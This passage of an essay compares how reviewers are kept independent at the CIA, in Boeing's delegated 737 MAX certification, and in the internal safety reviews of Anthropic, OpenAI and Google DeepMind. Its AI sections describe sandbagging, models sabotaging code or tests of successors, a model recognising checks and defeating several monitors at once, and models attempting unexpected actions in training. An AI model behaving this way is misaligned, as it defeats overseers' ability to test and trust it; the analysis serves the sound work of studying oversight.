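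The inquiry ended in early 2008, when Helgerson agreed to change his office's procedures. The changes included adding an ombudsman to hear complaints from people under investigation and an officer to check the quality of the office's work. Helgerson stayed until he retired in 2009. The CIA says the dispute did not stop the office from doing its job and that he embraced the changes. They seem reasonable as written, and giving people a proper chance to answer allegations can make a report more accurate. But nobody outside the CIA can tell whether investigators later dropped a question or softened a finding, because that would leave little trace.

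The law therefore protected Helgerson from dismissal by the Director but did not stop the Director from intervening in how Helgerson worked. A reviewer who has criticised an agency also needs complaints about the review to be handled by someone the agency's head does not control. Inspectors general from other departments, with the right security clearances, could have examined the same complaints and reported to the congressional committees. They, like Deitz, could have recommended an ombudsman.

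Reviewers also need to protect the evidence, and keeping copies outside the reviewed team's control can reduce the risk of losing it. Helgerson's staff had recorded what they saw on the tapes, but after the CIA destroyed the tapes, nobody could repeat the count or look for something the staff had missed. Access to the supporting papers was also limited. When the chairman of the White House oversight board asked for source documents behind the report, Helgerson told him in *Letter re Report of Special Review* to request those written by the General Counsel's office from that office, whose lawyer had found no deviation on the tapes.

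Legal protection also depends on someone holding the post permanently. Christopher Sharpley had been acting Inspector General since 2015 when the Senate considered him for the permanent post in 2017, according to the record of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing*. An acting Inspector General who wants the permanent job needs the President's nomination, so he has a reason to avoid offending the administration whose agency he reviews.

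## Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator

US law stopped the CIA's Director from dismissing the Inspector General who criticised his agency. The engineers who checked Boeing's 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had no comparable protection because they worked for Boeing. Some of them knew about weaknesses in the aircraft's new flight-control software years before it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. They discussed several of these weaknesses with colleagues, but congressional investigators found no evidence that they told the FAA.

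### Who does the FAA's checking

Before a manufacturer can sell a new aircraft in the United States, the FAA must certify that the design meets safety rules. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work, which it has done for more than 50 years. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who examine designs and test results and decide on the FAA's behalf whether they comply. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes in detail how this worked at Boeing.

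Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, then called authorized representatives. It appointed, paid and supervised them, so their position was not independent of the company, but they had much better access to designers and test data than an outsider would. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers and regularly dealt with them directly. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

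The FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorizations (ODAs) in 2005, partly to reduce the number of questions its own experts had to answer. After the change, managers and advisers at Boeing stood between the FAA and the employees who represented it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities that examined the 737 MAX's certification, concluded that these layers prevented the representatives from freely passing on their concerns.

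The FAA still issues the final certificate and is responsible for the decision. It is supposed to do the riskiest checks itself, such as those on safety-critical or novel features, and delegate the routine ones. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 representatives. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA's checks on delegated companies often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

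### How Boeing described MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA requires a test in which pilots make a steep, high-speed turn. When pilots pulled back on the control column during this turn, they felt its resistance slacken instead of changing smoothly.

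Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing had a large financial interest in making MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

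In June 2013 Boeing employees recorded their concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. One of the authorized representatives agreed to this plan.

The FAA itself treats MCAS as part of the speed trim system, so the description was not false. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee in September 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS and had repeatedly identified it to regulators by name as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS but objects to how Boeing presented it, because the FAA used such descriptions to decide what to examine closely. According to the Transportation Department's Inspector General, Boeing presented MCAS in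 early briefings as a change to an existing system and said it would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not make it an area of emphasis.

### The 2016 redesign

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the MAX did not meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall, when the wings lose lift. The change raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The original version had also required a high reading of the forces on the aircraft, which would occur only in a hard manoeuvre. Boeing dropped this condition for low speeds, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS during an ordinary climb.

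The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after this change or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Boeing also failed to update the affected certification plans. The change reached some parts of the FAA and not others:

- The FAA's test pilots in Seattle knew, because the redesign affected flight tests in which they took part, but they did not tell other FAA offices.
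- The office that oversaw Boeing's delegated work did not find out until after the first crash.
- The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which handled pilot training requirements, did not find out until then either.

Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The group agreed, believing that pilots would almost never encounter the system. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

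The confusion extended to Boeing's management. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on advice from the programme's engineers. If an FAA official had asked him to confirm that the redesign was safe, he could therefore have given a sincere but wrong answer.

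### What the representatives knew

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react to this type of fault within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing those documents with the FAA and had no duty to do so.

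Representatives also noticed specific flaws in the design. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly countered a test pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots played down these concerns. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was no real violation of a requirement, and nobody passed the concerns to the FAA.

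The same reluctance to report affected the "AOA Disagree" alert, which was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 and did not inform the FAA. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The alert was not safety-critical, but it was part of the certified design, so those aircraft did not match what the FAA had approved.

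The House Transportation Committee acknowledges that representatives did not always break FAA rules when they kept these concerns from the agency. Their job was to decide whether a design complied with specific requirements, and no rule required them to report concerns about a compliant design. The FAA therefore received findings of compliance without the doubts that some representatives had expressed inside Boeing.

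### What the FAA missed before the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. The same aircraft had the same fault on a flight the day before, but landed safely because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser. That crew did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

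Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the crash did not mention MCAS, and neither did an emergency FAA directive the next day. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, again because of false sensor readings. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

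The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated that review to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA specialists could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel believed that if the specialists had known, they would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser and discovered that it could overpower the pilots' other controls.

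*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Department of Transportation Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It is therefore hard to blame the crashes only on people who ignored the rules, since the process allowed the FAA to approve the aircraft without that understanding.

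### The criminal cases

The criminal charge against Boeing concerned a decision that the FAA had not delegated. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group was responsible for determining how much training pilots needed. In a settlement with Boeing, the Justice Department (2021) stated that two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. It charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States from November 2016 to December 2018. According to the statement of facts attached to the settlement, the pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS also worked at low speeds, but did not correct the group's mistaken belief. FAA officials made the training decision themselves but got it wrong because they depended on Boeing for the facts.

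Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under the settlement, which postponed prosecution. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, according to AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021). Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went into a fund for the families of those who died. Prosecutors separately charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, with fraud. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, so, as in the MI5 case, the organisation's admission did not settle whether an individual was guilty.

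In May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud (US Justice Department, *United States v. Boeing Company*). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement on 29 May 2025 (Boeing, 2025). OPB (2025) reported objections from a lawyer for many of the families and from two senators, who had warned that letting Boeing avoid accountability would be a serious mistake. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, so the case never went to trial.

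### Pressure and fear of retaliation

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about "undue pressure". Of those who responded, 39% perceived such pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, told the committee they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

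The 39% figure is ambiguous because the House Transportation Committee describes it in one place as the share who had experienced pressure and in another as the share who perceived potential pressure. An engineer could perceive potential pressure without ever having been pressured. The survey also can't show how people who didn't respond felt. Some employees may have stayed silent out of fear, or those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

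The 29% figure is perhaps more worrying, because it concerns whether Boeing would find out about pressure at all. A representative who fears the consequences of reporting a manager is unlikely to complain, and unless the company asks about that fear, as Boeing did, it could mistake the lack of complaints for independence.

An expert panel set up under a 2020 law examined the problem again and reported in February 2024, after reviewing thousands of pages of Boeing documents and drawing on more than 250 interviews. By then Boeing had reorganised how it managed its delegated engineers, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that influence who is laid off. It did not measure how often they did so, but engineers could realise that an unwelcome finding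 might affect next year's pay without ever seeing a colleague punished.

FAA employees also felt pressure, although Boeing did not pay them. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. Among respondents in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and 69% of those who did said they were comfortable reporting safety issues. Still, the results suggest that replacing Boeing's representatives with government employees would not by itself remove the pressure.

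### Whether delegation itself was at fault

Regulators around the world delegate certification work because aircraft have become so complex that a manufacturer's engineers often know more about a particular system than anyone in government. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. To do all this work itself, the FAA would need to hire many more engineers, probably from the same companies. These engineers would have to learn each new design from its designers, and their knowledge would go out of date as the designs changed.

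US airlines' impressive safety record, which defenders of delegation can also cite, is weak evidence of how well the FAA certified the MAX. From 2010 to 2018, these airlines had one passenger death while operating more than 10 million flights a year, a record that the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, cited to foreign regulators in May 2019. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so this count excludes them. Most aircraft in service during those years also had designs that predated the ODA system, and the record owes much to pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

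The MAX evidence gives some support to delegation, because Boeing's representatives were good at finding problems. They asked about single-sensor failure and repeated activation, the two features of MCAS that mattered most in the crashes. A small team of FAA engineers, some of them new, probably would not have noticed these sooner. The representatives' concerns did not reach anyone who could overrule Boeing, but a better reporting system could have fixed that without ending delegation.

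The FAA also did not use its power to overrule Boeing on the 787's batteries. During the plane's development, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container, according to G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to Congress. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which approved the batteries without an enclosure. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container.

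However, even a well-managed system of delegation depends partly on manufacturers to identify risks. The FAA is supposed to review novel and dangerous features itself, but it often learns from the manufacturer which features those are. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim influenced what the FAA knew about the system and whether it looked further. A regulator that relies on the company to identify risks may delegate the wrong tasks. It also loses expertise as it delegates more, so it becomes less able to notice a misleading description.

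FAA employees' unions had warned about this in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They objected to plans to shift resources from examining designs early to auditing them after approval, arguing that late audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. Delegating the review of familiar parts, such as a seat or door design that has flown for decades, is easier to defend because the FAA can compare the company's findings with years of experience. For a system like MCAS, the FAA needed its own engineers to read the failure analysis and try the fault in a simulator before deciding what to delegate.

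### The 2020 law and oversight since the door-plug accident

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It addressed several of the failures in the MAX case:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command work and how they can fail.
- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for its delegated unit.
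- Members of the unit can contact the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can face penalties.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on critical design features.

The disclosure rule probably covers information like the 2012 simulator result, which Boeing said it had not been required to share. But manufacturers still pay the people who check their designs, and the expert panel reported its findings on salaries and layoffs in 2024, more than three years after the law passed.

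Two months after Congress acted, the Transportation Department's Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The Inspector General still considered it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's delegated unit. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still short of engineering resources. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation Committee, promised to press the FAA to implement the new law "without delay" (House Transportation Committee, 2021).

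On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers at the factory had removed the panel for a repair, and Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. This was a manufacturing failure, so better checks on the MAX's design would not have prevented it. The FAA increased its inspections at Boeing and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

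An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had already taken back Boeing's power to issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

This arrangement gives the FAA an unusual chance to test its delegated inspectors. If Boeing's employees consistently find fewer defects in their weeks than FAA inspectors find in theirs, they are probably missing or excusing some. The comparison would work only if Boeing could not choose which aircraft to present each week. Otherwise, it could save its best-built aircraft for the FAA inspectors.

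## Internal safety reviews at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to use or sell. Boeing had less freedom with the 737 MAX, because its engineers could approve parts of the aircraft but the FAA still had to certify it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make the decision under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Employees test the model, other employees review the results, and an executive or a committee decides. When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

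The result of a safety test on an AI model depends partly on how good the testers are at getting the model to perform. A model that fails when testers ask it to help break into a computer network may succeed a month later with better tools or instructions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs significantly differently in a safety test than it would in real use. A reviewer may therefore have to question the model's behaviour during the test as well as the reviewed team's account of it.

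### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released. It also covers models used only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than the models in earlier reports.

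Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of Anthropic's directors, only after approving it. The board and the trust also receive the internal comments, so they can see whether anyone disagreed.

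This is second-line work in the IIA's three lines model. The Responsible Scaling Officer is especially far from being an auditor, because the same person approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has reduced the conflict over violation reports by letting staff send them to at least one other executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member.

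The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the claim that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company can nearly always point to a less careful competitor. But the people who draft and approve the report also judge how much their argument depends on that claim.

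Anthropic's most unusual safeguard is its promise to show the final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Many of them will know whether the report describes their own systems correctly, which an outside reader could not judge. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. But Boeing's representatives also knew about the flaws in MCAS, so wide circulation will help only if Anthropic's employees are more willing to object than those representatives were.

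About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report on time without checking whether the report was correct.

Anthropic's published history of the policy includes an October 2024 review of the first year under it, which is one example of what the company's internal checks can find (Anthropic, 2026). The company admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some of its tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required.

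These admissions are more believable than Anthropic's conclusion that the failures posed minimal risk, because there the company was judging its own mistakes. Weak testing techniques make a model look less capable than it is, which is the most serious error in a safety test. Anthropic also responded to two of the failures partly by loosening its rules. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, it argued, and said its methods could not yet support confident predictions about the safety margin. Both changes may have been reasonable, but an outside auditor would have reported each breach separately from the decision to change the rule.

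### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework, last published in full in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

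Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff. If the model stays below the thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. The group can also ask for a deeper investigation, which might include laboratory studies or tests by outside specialists. If the model crosses a threshold, the group reads a second report, on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones.

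OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who repeatedly objected to profitable releases, and unlike a President removing the CIA's Inspector General, it would not have to give Congress a reason.

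OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive through its Safety and Security Committee, which is more independent of management than the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025), and under the framework the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, chief executive Sam Altman had left the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The OpenAI Foundation says that Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at a US government agency, is also joining the committee.

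The committee's sources of information are less independent than its position. Under the framework, it gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership, whose decisions it may need to reverse. The framework does not give it its own investigators or a right to run tests. A director could ask for more information, but would first need a reason to suspect that a report left something out. IPCO was in a similar position with MI5, although its inspectors chose which files to open.

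OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the EU, makes a firmer commitment. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not release the model until it has reduced that risk. But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable. For details of who decides, the document refers readers to the older framework, which lets leadership accept any remaining risk. The commitment therefore blocks a release only when leadership itself considers the model too dangerous, and in that case leadership presumably would not want to release it anyway.

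OpenAI's handling of uncertain results is more reassuring. It has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence that it had. This avoids treating a lack of evidence as proof that the model has not crossed the threshold. When a test is known to underestimate what a model can do, a company that waits for proof will sometimes act too late.

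OpenAI has been changing this system since the summer. It dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Testing may have continued, but the effect of the change on independence depends on who the testers now report to, since a tester who moves into a product team gets a manager with a launch date to meet.

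Two days after that summary, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this about its own product, but it already had a model in the most dangerous class while it was writing the rules for that class.

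OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews between the stages of a model's development. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review their conclusions, so it might not see all of them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, says the company now also asks for a safety case, a structured argument that a model will behave acceptably, with evidence gathered throughout training.

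### Who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google has several bodies with overlapping roles. According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The launch reviews are complemented by an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility. This council evaluates research and projects against Google's principles, and it also advises and partners with the teams behind them. Co-founder Shane Legg leads a fourth body, the AGI Safety Council.

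Senior people who know the technology sit on these bodies, and having Alphabet directors present helps the board understand the subject before anything goes wrong. But a council that partners with a team on a project is poorly placed to judge the result afterwards, for the same reason the IIA tells auditors not to assess work they were recently responsible for.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the capability levels at which a model would need extra protection. Version 3.1, released on 17 April, added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls that section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on the company's judgement with limited outside accountability. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety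 Index* (2026). Its reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release independently of Google DeepMind's executives.

Meta and xAI score much lower on the same index. Meta has published a safety framework that explains how it identifies risks, and it pays outsiders for finding flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta set up a way to audit the framework, and criticises it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could deter the employees an auditor would most want to hear from. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of a procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Either might exist without being public, since xAI was one of the companies that did not answer the index's survey, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a procedure it has not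 published.

### Who produces the evidence for each claim

A decision to release a model depends on claims that need quite different kinds of evidence. The table below sets out what the companies' policies and statements provide for. "Staff" means the company's own employees, and the first row shows who makes the overall decision.

| Claim | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
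| Overall decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, after internal comments | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Launch Review forum |
| Dangerous capability | Staff test the model, and outsiders do so "as appropriate" | Staff test the model, and outsiders do so if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Staff assess the model; unnamed outsiders also tested Gemini 3 |
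| Strength of safeguards | Staff attack the safeguards, and so do outsiders, for rewards | Staff report to the advisory group; outsiders attack the safeguards if OpenAI asks | Company's own judgement |
| The model's alignment | Staff assess it, and outsiders do so "as appropriate" | Staff report to the advisory group, which may ask outside experts for an opinion | Staff assess it, with methods Google called exploratory for Gemini 3 Pro |
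| Speed-up of AI research | Staff judge it, partly using ratings by Anthropic's own models | Staff test for it as one of three tracked capabilities | Staff test for it as one of several tracked capabilities |
| Security | Staff describe it in the Risk Report | Outside auditors examine the company's controls | Company's own judgement against a standard it calls Security Level 2+ |
| Use inside the company | Staff describe it in the Risk Report, which at least 200 employees can read in full | Automated monitors alert OpenAI's own responders | Framework covers it; company's own judgement |

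Outsiders get the best evidence when they can test the model or its safeguards directly. A hacker who earns a reward for getting past Anthropic's filters has shown that the filters can fail, whatever Anthropic's staff believed. Anthropic acknowledges the value of these outsiders in its goal of making its own attackers better at finding such flaws than everyone in its rewards programme combined. A lack of reported successful attacks is weaker evidence that the filters work, because a serious criminal would not hand over a working method for a modest reward.

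OpenAI's security audits also provide some independent evidence. The company undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside firm checks whether controls such as access restrictions worked over a period of months, and it is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These audits suit ordinary business risks, and a company can pass them but still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

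Outsiders have much less information about the bottom row. OpenAI now monitors all its most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning (training by reward), along with its evaluations and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One set of monitors checks for patterns in the model's internal activity, a second checks its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can then review the full transcript. This is potentially excellent evidence, because the system records what a model did without relying on anyone's memory. But OpenAI designed the monitors, chose what triggers an alert and employs the people who respond. An outside reviewer who saw only a summary of the alerts would learn nothing about incidents that didn't trigger one.

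Companies sometimes do more than their policies require. The Future of Life Institute praises OpenAI's external testing as strong, although the company's written policies make most of it optional. Companies may also disclose too little for outsiders to judge what they do. Google reported outside testing of Gemini 3, a model family from November 2025, without naming the testers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that he saw no reason to withhold the names, since named testers could confirm the basic facts and say whether anything had alarmed them. His complaint is fair, although it is not evidence that the tests were bad. Obsolete noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders therefore could not check whether those members also ran the projects the group advised on.

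### The sabotage risk reports and their reviewers

The alignment row in the table is the hardest to check. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The most serious worry inside an AI company is sabotage. A model that writes much of the company's code could hide a flaw in it, or distort the tests that staff use to judge the model's successor. Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report in 2025, about the models it was then using and selling, and concluded that the risk was very low but not entirely negligible.

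Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed that report. Anthropic published the reviews with the report in October 2025. Both groups agreed with the report's estimate of the risk but had doubts about parts of its evidence and argument. This was better than simple approval because readers could see which reasons had persuaded the reviewers, and because Anthropic published criticism it could have kept private.

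The internal team had the usual advantages and conflicts of interest of an in-house reviewer. METR's staff did not work for Anthropic, but an outside reviewer of such a report depends on the developer for facts it can't easily see, such as how much of a model's internal use the monitoring covers. If the developer is mistaken about that figure, both reviewers could accept it, and their agreement would add little evidence that it is correct.

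The argument in a sabotage report can also be weaker than it looks if several pieces of evidence share a fault. Anthropic expects such an argument to combine limits on what models can access, tests showing that they cannot sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive. Suppose, for illustration, that three of these safeguards would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises when people are checking it and can defeat all three, they miss it about 5.1% of the time, roughly fifty times as often. An outside reviewer can identify the shared weakness from the report alone, but needs to experiment on the model to find out whether the 5% should be 0.5% or 50%.

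Anthropic has continued to write these reports. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which its policy then required a full argument about misalignment. But it admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a sabotage report for the model anyway. Like OpenAI's treatment of uncertain thresholds, this was the right response to a test that could no longer produce a clear result.

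Anthropic's current policy gives fairly strong protection to the independence of outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. A developer can punish such a reviewer for unwelcome findings by not inviting it back.

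Redactions are also less of a problem than in the MI5 case. Outside reviewers receive the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can say publicly whether the redactions in the published version are reasonable, and whether any of them matter to a disagreement.

However, Anthropic does not promise in its policy to give outside reviewers any of the records behind the report. It says only that it expects to spend "some time" answering their follow-up questions. It does not commit to letting them search its logs, interview staff of their choosing or run their own tests on an unreleased model. Reviewers can therefore check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they have to take much of that evidence on trust. The review also tends to come late, as Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it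 to the board and the trust, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and says it will try to have the review finish before the board and the trust look at the report.

Outside review is compulsory in only two cases. The first is when the trust asks for it. The second is when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. GovAI, an AI policy research group, values the Risk Reports for their transparency but observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". This reliance extends to the second case, because Anthropic's own assessment of its model affects whether anyone outside must check that assessment.

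### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

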